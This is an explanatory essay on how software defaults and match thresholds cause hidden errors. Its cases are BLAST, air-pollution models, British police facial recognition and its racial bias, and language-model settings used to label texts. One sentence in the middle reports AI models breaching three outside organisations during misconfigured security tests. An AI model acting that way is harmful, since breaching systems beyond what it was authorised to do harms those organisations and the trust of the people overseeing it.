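### A misread limit in BLAST

BLAST, a program from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), searches a database for genetic sequences similar to a given one. Its parameter *max_target_seqs* limits how many matches it reports, and a biologist who sets it to 5 would expect the five best. In 2018 Shah and colleagues reported that it did not work that way. According to *BLAST-QC*, NCBI replied that users had misunderstood the parameter, but it also traced the behaviour Shah and colleagues had seen to "overly aggressive optimization" introduced in 2012, and patched it. The paper on *iBLAST*, a program that searches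 a database in pieces and merges the results, describes the parameter as biased towards the first matches the search finds. In its largest case study, standard BLAST missed 13,171 of 837,942 top matches, or 1.57 percent. That rate is low, but a biologist whose best match is missing will see a list of genuine matches with respectable scores and no sign that a better one exists.

### Why nobody noticed

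In all three cases the wrong output looked reasonable. If PM10 stays 10 micrograms higher for a week in a city where 100 people die each day, the difference between 0.41 and 0.27 percent is about one death, and no epidemiologist could have rejected the higher figure on sight. If the default had made pollution appear to prevent deaths, someone would probably have investigated within days, much as administrators noticed when they lost data because of a default Hadoop directory.

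Nothing triggered a warning in the software either, because *gam* met its own convergence rule once a round changed the fit by less than 0.001. A program can check that a setting is a valid number, but it usually cannot check that the setting suits the user's question. Errors in the setup of a whole test environment can also go unnoticed. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its AI models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests, and the misconfiguration had gone unnoticed since April.

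Users also had no correct answer to compare with the output. Nobody can count the deaths in Pittsburgh that PM10 caused, for example. The researchers who measured these errors had to create cases with a known answer, such as artificial death data with a built-in effect of 0.51 percent or brain scans in which nobody performed a task. For BLAST, searching the same database a second way was enough to show that matches were missing. Without such a comparison, users can judge a setting only by whether its results look right.

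Past success with a setting can be misleading too. The *gam* defaults caused trouble when the effect was small and the model had at least two flexible curves, so a user who tested the function on a textbook example with one curve would have found nothing wrong. A setting can also become unsuitable as the data grow. *AssayBLAST v2* describes a tool that ran BLAST with a fixed cutoff, which rejected a match if chance alone would be expected to produce more than 1,000 equally good ones. Larger databases produce more chance matches, so beyond 300 megabytes the tool began to miss valid matches for short sequences with two or more mismatches.

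When everyone uses the same default, the error is harder still to find, because scientists normally take agreement between studies as evidence that a result is right. Suppose $n$ studies of equal size each have a random error with standard deviation $s$, and all share a bias $b$. The random error in their average shrinks to $s/\sqrt{n}$, but the bias stays at $b$ for any $n$. Dominici and colleagues showed this by simulating the whole 90-city study 100 times. With the default settings, all 100 pooled estimates were above the true value, because combining the cities had greatly reduced the random error but not the bias.

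Shared defaults make results comparable, but they could also be the reason two laboratories get the same result, and a third laboratory using the same software would not show whether they were. Researchers who test a claim on several language models with the same prompt and temperature can be misled in the same way. In brain imaging, false results can even recur in the same place. Eklund and colleagues mapped the false clusters from their two-group comparisons and found that the large ones appeared most often in the posterior cingulate. Several teams could therefore have wrongly reported activity there and cited one another as confirmation.

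## Thresholds: choosing which errors to make

The stopping rule in the air pollution study had a clearly better setting that took only a little more computing time. Match thresholds rarely have a clearly better setting, because moving a threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so someone has to decide which errors to accept. British police chiefs faced that decision in 2024, after tests showed that the face search on their national database returned wrong people far more often when the photograph showed a Black or Asian person than a White one. They raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the difference, but soon lowered it again.

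### The threshold with the lowest cost

Suppose a system gives every case a calibrated probability, meaning that of all the cases it puts at 0.2, 20 percent turn out to be real. Call the probability for one case $p$, the cost of a false positive $C_{FP}$ and the cost of a false negative $C_{FN}$, and count a correct decision as costing nothing. Flagging the case is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so it costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ on average. Leaving it alone costs $p\,C_{FN}$ on average. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

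$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The right-hand side is the threshold with the lowest expected cost. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a hospital only has to say how many false alarms would be as bad as one missed case of sepsis, rather than put a price on the missed case.

If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05. The emergency-department sepsis model mentioned earlier used this threshold. If its probabilities are calibrated, a hospital that uses it is acting as though that ratio were right, whether or not anyone there has thought about it. A threshold of 0.04 would raise the ratio to 24.

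The threshold is much higher when false positives are worse than false negatives. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91.

The formula assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, although the fiftieth in a shift probably does more than the first, because by then the nurses have stopped paying attention. It also adds together harms to different people, which is already a judgement about fairness. In a police search, for example, a miss may harm the offender's next victim, while a false positive harms an innocent person.

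Even without calibrated probabilities, overseers can compare two thresholds by counting errors. In the invented fraud example, raising the threshold from 60 to 80 removed 65 false alarms and added 15 missed frauds. The change is worthwhile only if a missed fraud is less than 65/15, or about 4.3, times as bad as a false alarm.

### Why a match score is not a probability

A face recognition program converts each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. Each vendor has its own scale, and a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80 percent chance that the photographs show the same person. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable. The laboratory tested the Cognitec program that British police use on their national database.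 At a threshold of 0.8, the program found the right person in 99.0 percent of searches when that person was in the database. When the person was absent, it still returned somebody in 2.7 percent of searches.

The chance that a result is correct therefore depends on how often the person police are looking for is in the database. If that person is there in half of searches, about 97 percent of the searches that return anyone will include the right person. If the person is there in only 5 percent of searches, the figure falls to about 66 percent with the same software and threshold.

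The chance that a search result includes the right person also depends on who is in the photograph, because error rates differ between groups. If we assume for illustration that 5 percent of people are in the database, the laboratory's figures imply that a search with a result would include the right person about 99 percent of the time for White subjects and about 35 percent of the time for Black women. Any realistic share would leave a gap, so no single conversion from score to probability could be right for both groups.

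To use the cost formula, a police force would have to work out for itself, from records of past searches, how often a result at each score was correct. Otherwise it has to count errors at each threshold.

### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Whichever method the force uses, it needs a view on how bad each error is. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid such views. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence to be strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is sound. People rightly demand much more certainty about the drug, for ethical reasons. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly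 accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. This also seems better for the people acting, since their needs differ. A doctor vaccinating children and a vet vaccinating animals may need different levels of assurance that the same batch is free of live virus, and the scientist who tested it can't choose one level that suits both.

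Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence in something is different from accepting a statement about that confidence, and he may be right. But Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) raises a harder problem for him. It describes how pathologists studying whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer counted different numbers of tumours in the same slides of rat livers. Counting borderline cases as tumours risks needless regulation, and leaving them out risks exposing the public to a carcinogen. A pathologist has to choose between these risks before anyone can calculate a probability from the counts.

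A vendor that ships a face search with a preset threshold goes against Jeffrey's recommendation. The program returns a list of names without probabilities and leaves out anyone who scored just below the threshold. The vendor has decided for its customers who counts as a possible match, without knowing whether they are looking for a shoplifter or a missing child.

Customers may be free to change the vendor's threshold, but few software users change a setting, and choosing a different threshold sensibly requires knowing the error rates at other thresholds. A vendor could satisfy most of Jeffrey's requirements by publishing those rates separately for each group and requiring the customer to enter a threshold before the program will run. Douglas's point would still apply, since the vendor would have to choose which photographs to test on and which groups to distinguish, but the customer would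 have a real choice of threshold.

Amazon's online face-matching service, Rekognition, had a default threshold of 80 percent, which became the subject of a public dispute in 2018. That July, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the default to compare photographs of every member of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the service wrongly matched 28 members. People of colour made up about 20 percent of Congress but 39 percent of the false matches.

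Amazon replied that 80 percent was suitable for recognizing everyday objects and that it advised police to use at least 95 percent. Soon afterwards it said police should use 99. It also said it had run its own version of the test at 99 percent, with a much larger set of photographs, and found no false matches. Amazon was right that the ACLU's setting was a poor one for police work, but that setting was Amazon's default, and the service did not require police to change it. In early 2019 a sheriff's office in Oregon that used Rekognition told the news site Gizmodo that it applied no threshold at all. Amazon suspended police use of the service in June 2020 and later extended the suspension indefinitely.

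### Testing the British police database

The Police National Database pools intelligence from all 43 forces in England and Wales and several other agencies. Officers have been able to search it by face since 2013, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. They submit a picture of an unknown person, typically from a security camera, a phone or social media, and the software compares it with about 19 million custody images, which police take of people they detain. Police call this retrospective facial recognition because it uses pictures taken earlier, and forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

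The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software in the winter of 2023. The laboratory searched about 180,000 real custody images using photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from the police cadets and agencies for actors and extras. The database also contained a custody-style photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, but not in 3,914 others.

With no threshold at all, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. A threshold matters when the person is absent, because without one the program will always return the closest faces it has, and all of them will be wrong. The laboratory measured both kinds of search at five thresholds:

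| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

A false positive here is a search for an absent person that returned at least one face. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for Black men was only 0.4 percent, so most of the difference between Black and White subjects came from Black women. The rate also differed by age: it was 5.2 percent for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 percent for those over 41.

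The size of the disparity depends on whether one measures it as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for Black women is about 100 times the 0.1 percent rate for White women. At 0.7 it is only about five times as high (71.6 against 14.9 percent), but the gap grows from about 10 percentage points to 57. The ratio of 100 is very imprecise because hardly any searches for White women produced a false positive at 0.8. The finding that White subjects have a lower rate than Asian and Black subjects is much firmer, since such a difference would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests.

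A threshold of 0.9 removes the false positives but creates a smaller disparity in the misses. At that setting, the software found 97.9 percent of Asian subjects, 91.3 percent of White subjects and 86.9 percent of Black subjects. A false positive can turn someone whose photograph is in the database into a suspect. The laboratory notes that this person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the submitted picture. A miss spares the person police are looking for and may harm a victim.

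The same figures show what each step down would buy. Take 1,000 searches for people who are in the database and 1,000 for people who are not:

| Change in threshold | Extra right people found | Extra searches returning only wrong people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 55 | 2 |
| 0.85 to 0.80 | 16 | 25 |
| 0.80 to 0.75 | 5 | 104 |
| 0.75 to 0.70 | 3 | 195 |

Almost anyone would take the first step, but the last step makes sense only for someone who thinks missing a suspect is about 65 times as bad as receiving a wrong lead. Whether to take the steps in between depends on the crime, how carefully officers check their leads, and how many of the people they search for are in the database.

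Police cannot simply copy these numbers. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp, with the face turned towards the camera, while stills from security cameras are often blurred and taken from an angle. Poor images change the range of scores, so the laboratory says a threshold may need tuning for each use. The police database is also about 100 times larger than the test database, which gives every search many more chances to find a lookalike.

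The test database also contained equal numbers of images of men and women from each of the three ethnic groups, but the people police search for are not so evenly divided. The laboratory therefore recalculated its results with the volunteers weighted to match arrest figures. At a threshold of 0.7, the share of searches for people absent from the database that returned somebody fell from 34 to 13 percent, mainly because White men, who have the lowest error rate, make up about 69 percent of arrests. Black women make up about 1 percent of arrests but would be 9 percent of the people wrongly placed at the top of the list.

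### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The two journalists obtained documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, and acknowledged in the documents that this significantly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match also fell, from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change.

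Accounts of the timing differ. Wilding and Boffey write that the reversal came the month after the increase. The policing inspectorate later reviewed the episode. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, a trade-press summary of the inspectorate's report, the council announced the new threshold to chief constables in November 2024 and lowered it again later that month. The two accounts largely agree if the chiefs heard about the bias in September and acted on it in November. The inspectorate's dates are probably more reliable, because it was examining the decision officially. In both accounts, the stricter setting lasted only weeks.

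Nobody outside the police knows what the threshold is now, because the Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists. The Home Office says that at the police setting, the software found the right person in over 99 percent of the laboratory's searches. The laboratory measured 97.4 percent at 0.85 and 99.0 percent at 0.80, so the setting is probably about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

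The forces' complaint counts any possible match as a "lead", right or wrong, so the fall from 56 to 14 percent could mean that police lost most of their useful results or very few of them. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7 percent of the right matches. If the same was true of police pictures, at most about 15 of the original 56 results in every 100 searches could have included the right person, and nearly all the results that disappeared were wrong. But if police pictures are much worse than the test pictures, true matches score lower too, and the stricter setting would have removed many of them. To find out which happened, a force would have had to follow up a sample of the lost results.

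A more recent figure suggests an even more permissive search. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by a company that sells face-matching software, cites the inspectorate as saying that 74 percent of searches returned a possible match in the year to March 2026. This figure may include searches of forces' own local databases, so it may not be comparable with the earlier 56 percent.

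### The arguments over the reversal

Police argue that a false positive does little harm. A trained operator looks at every face the software returns, an investigating officer then reviews any match the operator confirms, and both are supposed to look for other evidence before acting. The Home Office calls the results intelligence rather than evidence, and says that these checks were in place before the tests and that police have since reissued the existing training and guidance to remind users of them. A miss, however, can leave a rapist unidentified. Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable responsible for the database, told DESIblitz, a British Asian news site, that the decision to restore the old threshold "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public.

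If the checks work, the cost formula supports her, because a low threshold is justified when false positives do little harm. There is some evidence about how well the officers involved in this case catch the machine's errors.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, objected to the trade-off itself, asking whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He told Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He also said that wrong matches waste police time, which would be a reason to avoid a low threshold even by the forces' own standards. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, accepts that there may be a place for retrospective searches if the law restricts them as it does DNA and fingerprints. But it wants police to stop using the current algorithm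 at what it calls "biased settings".

The case of Alvi Choudhury shows how much harm a false positive can do. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that police arrested him for a burglary 100 miles away after a face match, although he offered evidence that he had been at work meetings in Southampton that day. His photograph was on file only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021. The officers' checks did not prevent the new arrest, though a stricter threshold might have. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests after mistaken face matches as of March 2026. One of the men, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail.

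Critics also objected to the secrecy. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data in Britain, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. For over a year, the regulator could not question the decision because it did not know about it.

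### What the inspectors found

In November 2025 the home secretary asked the policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine retrospective searches, and it reported a year later. Its press notice for the report, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, calls the technology a valuable tool when officers use it properly. The inspectors found that police had taken steps against the bias but needed to do more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests. Some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match through further enquiries. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the report on a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on a match, "which led to inappropriate investigative action".

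A Home Office survey published at the same time supports the same conclusion. According to Biometric Update, about a third of the officers were wrong or unsure whether a face match counts as legal evidence of identity, which it does not, and nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. Only 779 people replied, or 13 percent of the database's eligible users, and they may have been more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

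The inspectors could not say for certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported none from these searches by November 2025, but the record-keeping was too poor for that to be reassuring. Each force is supposed to audit 1 percent of its search records. LBC reports that two forces in England and Wales had audited the required number and ten had audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not get into the database, and 22 had submitted an incomplete return or none.

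The poor records also weaken the argument for lowering the threshold. Biometric Update reports that forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance, and often lacked the information to judge how much the searches helped investigations. The police chiefs reversed the change because it harmed "operational effectiveness", but few forces could have measured it at either setting.

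### The replacement algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software because the database runs that version. Cognitec released it in 2020 and has since reached version 5.9. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, a Cognitec manager said the upgrades had made matching more accurate and significantly reduced the bias. In independent American tests of the company's algorithms, the false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9 percent for an algorithm submitted around 2018 to 0.5 percent for one submitted in 2024. The police had therefore been choosing among thresholds for an old program, when a newer version might have given them better options.

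The Home Office chose to replace the current algorithm with MBSS, from the French company Idemia. In the laboratory's test, MBSS found 100 percent of the right people and produced no false positives in any group at every threshold between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's scale, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. On those images, choosing a threshold within that range involved no trade-off and so no value judgement. A trade-off will probably reappear with blurred or badly lit pictures, since true matches then score lower, but police should still find the choice much easier than with the current algorithm.

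The new software is late. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to test it operationally in early 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it was due to enter use that year. In November 2026 the Home Office said in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces would be able to roll it out "from next year". The inspectorate wants the new national system in place by December 2027. Until it is in place, officers will keep searching with the 2020 software at an undisclosed threshold.

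### Thresholds for live cameras

Live facial recognition scans the faces of people walking past a camera and alerts officers when one resembles someone on a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use NEC's software. Computer Weekly reported that an earlier test by the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant differences between demographic groups at a threshold of 0.6. The Metropolitan Police raised its threshold to 0.64 in July 2024. Essex Police used Corsight AI's software with a threshold of 55.

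These thresholds are on different vendors' scales, so the forces' strictness can be usefully compared only by the errors each setting produces on similar faces. NEC's 0.64 is not more permissive than a Cognitec threshold of 0.8 just because the number is lower, and Corsight's 55 is not equivalent to 0.55 on NEC's scale.

A live system needs a very low false positive rate because almost nobody who walks past is on the watchlist. POST, the British Parliament's research office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and that they led to 962 arrests. It puts the false positive rate at 0.0003 percent, or about three for every million faces. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the same crowds would have produced roughly 3,000 false alerts, more than the number of correct ones. POST gives the threshold as 0.6, but the force says it had raised this to 0.64 for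 most of that period.

Those ten false alerts could still have serious consequences. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, is suing the Metropolitan Police after its cameras wrongly identified him. He says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

Testing a threshold once may not be enough. Essex Police commissioned two independent studies of bias in its facial recognition cameras, and their results conflicted. One found that the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnic groups, according to Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The force paused use of the cameras while it worked with Corsight on the software and revised its procedures.

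Police are more open about their thresholds for live facial recognition than about the one for the national database. The government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, a log of operations at the port of Holyhead, lists a threshold of 0.64 for each one. Forces can lower the threshold themselves, and the MP Dawn Butler pointed out in 2024 that they don't need a judge's approval. South Wales Police's own rules require an officer who wants a threshold below 0.64 to apply for it "with a full rationale", according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

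## The settings of language models

A face search has one setting that matters most, but a researcher who asks a language model to sort texts into categories has at least six, some of which she may never see. Suppose she wants to know which of 10,000 newspaper articles report a protest. She picks a model and, if she is careful, a dated version of it, then writes a prompt that describes the task. If she uses a chat product, the company has also added a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before her prompt and that she usually can't read. She may also be able to set the temperature and the reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Finally, she needs a rule for converting the model's written answer into a yes or a no.

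The last of these can go wrong, even though it looks trivial. A rule that counts every answer containing the word "protest" as a yes will also count "This is not a protest". The risk is greater with models that write long answers. When McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) asked six models for only a label in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 wrote far more text than the others.

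She also has to define a protest. A human assistant would soon ask whether a strike or one man with a placard counts, but a model will label all 10,000 articles without asking. Halterman and Keith point out in *What is a protest anyway?* that the researcher may therefore never have to write a definition.

### Temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. It gives every possible next token a score, and the temperature $T$ determines how those scores become probabilities:

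$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of option $i$ and $p_i$ is the chance that the model picks it. With three options that score 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives:

| Temperature | Option scoring 2 | Option scoring 1 | Option scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, and a high one narrows them. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs take the token with the highest score instead. Two related settings remove unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

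Researchers often choose a temperature of 0 to get the same answer every time, but *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) found that identical requests at this setting could still produce different answers, and that the amount of variation depended on the model and the prompt. Repeatable answers aren't necessarily right. If the model's highest-scoring label for an article is wrong, a temperature of 0 will keep returning that wrong label.

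The default temperature differs between models, and a model's developer may not have chosen it. McLaren and colleagues ran each of their six models at its default, which was 0.6 for Qwen 3 and 1.0 for Gemma 3 and GPT OSS. The documentation for the other three gave no temperature, so Ollama, the program that ran the models, set it to 0.8. In the example above, the top option would have a probability of 0.82 at a temperature of 0.6, 0.73 at 0.8 and 0.67 at 1.0. A researcher who compares these six models at their defaults is therefore comparing them at three different temperatures.

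### Which settings users can still change

In *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Törnberg (2024) advised researchers to use one fixed version of a model throughout a project and to record it along with every parameter. He advised against using chat websites, which don't let researchers control the version or the parameters. A programming interface (API) gives access to stable versions, but he noted that companies tend to withdraw these fairly soon, after which nobody can repeat the work. He preferred models that researchers can download and run themselves.

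Since then, some companies have removed settings from the programming interface as well. Anthropic's *Release Notes* record that in August 2025 its model Claude Opus 4.1 stopped accepting temperature and top-p in the same request. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, temperature, top-p and top-k were all removed with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) tested seven models on the positions of political parties. It ran them at temperature 0 where it could but had to leave Claude Sonnet at its default.

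On the newer models, users can set reasoning effort instead of temperature. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, varied the temperature of OpenAI's older models and the effort of its newer ones. Effort does not replace temperature, because more reasoning may improve an answer without making it repeatable. Users also control it only partly. When Opus 4.7 reasons, it uses an "adaptive" mode, in which the model determines how much reasoning each task needs.

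A setting can also appear to work when it doesn't. OpenRouter ignores any temperature that users set for Opus 4.7. Until 22 June 2026, it also ignored its own reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models, although users could set effort another way. A researcher who used Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter in May 2026 could have asked for temperature 0 and high effort, received sensible answers, and reported two settings that never took effect.

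### The lower default in Claude Code

Anthropic sets the default effort level for its programming tool, Claude Code. According to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the default was high in February 2026, and some users complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which in its own tests was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Users soon reported that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April and called the reduction "the wrong tradeoff".

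The company had announced the change in a dialog box inside the product, and later added startup notices and a control for switching levels. Most users still stayed on medium. Some were probably content with it, but the episode suggests that telling people about a default does little to make them change it.

*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that many users felt the company had not been open about the change. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that a pop-up had told them about it. But people on the Pro version of the desktop app or of Cowork, a related product, could not change the default at the time.

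The complaints had other causes besides the lower default. On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, which made the model forgetful until the company fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April the company added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of the model's messages. It had tested the line internally for weeks and found no harm. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of tests and found a 3 percent drop on one evaluation. It removed the line on 20 April.

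Because the three changes came at different times and affected different sessions, users could tell that something was wrong but not what. A widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD, found that Claude had begun reading fewer files before it edited code. But she dated the shift from late February, before the default changed, and Cherny said she had partly mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained of sloppy work even though he had set effort to the maximum, so the bug could explain his experience but the changed default could not. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish the reports from ordinary grumbling, and neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems.

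None of this affected people who called the models directly through the API. But a researcher who labelled her articles through Claude Code in March could have had a different configuration from a colleague who did the same in February, even if both typed the same prompt.

### LLM hacking

A programmer will probably notice when a tool gets worse, because the code fails. A poor configuration is harder to notice when a social scientist uses a large language model (LLM) to label texts, because the labels look much like those from a good configuration. Researchers coined the term "LLM hacking" for cases where the configuration leads to a wrong scientific conclusion, whether or not anyone intended it.

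They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science that already had human labels. They had 18 models label the same texts, using five to seven prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a category is more common in one group of texts than another, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran every test twice, once on the human labels and once on a model's labels, and treated the human result as correct.

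A model's labels can lead to a false positive, where the test finds a difference that the human labels don't show. They can also miss a real difference or reverse its direction. The study defines risk as the average of the error rate on hypotheses with no difference and the error rate on hypotheses with one. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the rates were 26.3 percent false positives, 31.7 percent misses and 4.3 percent reversals, so

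$$\text{risk}=\frac{26.3+(31.7+4.3)}{2}\approx 31\ \text{percent}$$

The other strong models in the study also scored about 31 percent, and the smallest models scored about 50 percent, only slightly better than the 53 percent for labels assigned at random.

Accurate labels lowered the risk but did not remove it. On one task, a configuration scored 96 percent on a standard measure of accuracy (weighted F1), but its labels led to the wrong conclusion for 16 percent of hypotheses. A few errors can change the conclusion if most of them fall in one of the two groups being compared.

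Risk applies to a researcher who picks one reasonable configuration and accepts the result. The study's other measure, feasibility, is the share of hypotheses for which at least one tested configuration gives a wrong conclusion. For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, some combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Where a real difference existed, some combination hid it in 98.1 percent of cases and reversed it in 68.3 percent. Some combination nearly always gave the right answer too, but a reader who sees only one result can't tell whether it is right.

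Part of the measured risk comes from the cut-off for significance. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, this counts as an error in the study, although the two results are almost the same. Errors were most common near the cut-off, where the false positive rate approached 70 percent, but they remained common far from it, so borderline cases are only part of the explanation.

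None of the 18 models is among the strongest today. They include GPT-4o, from 2024, and downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Current models may well do better, since risk fell as models grew, but the gains were shrinking. In the Llama family, going from 1 billion to 8 billion learned weights cut the risk by about 14 percentage points, and going from 8 billion to 70 billion cut it by only 5 more.

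### Why a small average effect allows almost any result

The study found that a few paraphrased prompts, combined with a choice of model, could produce nearly any result. This seems to conflict with its finding that the type of prompt accounted for only about 0.1 percent of the explained variation in errors.

The second figure is an average over thousands of hypotheses. Suppose a researcher can use either of two prompts to test 100 hypotheses, all of them false. Each prompt produces 30 false positives, but only 10 are the same for both. Choosing one prompt over the other doesn't change how often the researcher goes wrong. But someone who tries both on each hypothesis and reports whichever gives a significant result will have 50 false findings instead of 30.

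The chance of finding at least one false positive rises quickly as more configurations are searched. If every configuration had an independent 26 percent chance of a false positive, ten configurations would give at least one 95 percent of the time. Real models share many of their mistakes, so finding a false positive takes longer. The study had about 90 or more configurations per task. Restricting the search to the seven best models lowered the share of false hypotheses that someone could make statistically significant from 94.4 to 69.7 percent.

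The 0.1 percent figure also reflects only two features of a prompt: whether it included worked examples and whether it was detailed or brief. The analysis did not record the exact wording, which is what a paraphrase changes. It explained only about 15 percent of the variation in errors, so effects specific to one prompt and one hypothesis could account for much of the rest. The researchers also note that a better prompt may reduce risk by making the labels more accurate, a benefit that their analysis would attribute to accuracy.

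A researcher who expects a difference and rewrites her prompt until the results make sense will tend to stop when she finds one, even if she has no bad intent. Choosing the configuration before seeing any results would prevent this.

### What 100 human labels can do

The team tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels to reduce the risk. Labels from models alone, or from models with some human labels mixed in, gave false positives in 30 to 38 percent of cases where there was no difference. With 100 human labels and a statistical correction, the rate fell to about the 5 percent that a significance test is supposed to allow. Using the 100 human labels without any model also protected well against false positives.

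In its simplest form, the correction compares the model's labels with human labels on a random sample, estimates the model's error in each group, and subtracts that error from the result. But 100 human labels give only a rough estimate of the error. Suppose a model labels 10,000 articles, half from each of two newspapers, and mislabels one in five, with its mistakes going equally in both directions. If humans check 50 articles from each newspaper, the corrected difference between the newspapers has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a real difference of 8 points would usually go undetected. With 500 human labels for each newspaper, the standard error falls to about 3 points, and a test would usually detect the difference.

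This trade-off appeared in the study, where the corrections raised the rate of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels. As with a police threshold, which method is better depends on how much harm each error does. Someone announcing a new discovery should worry about false positives and use the correction, while someone screening for effects worth a closer look might prefer to miss fewer of them.

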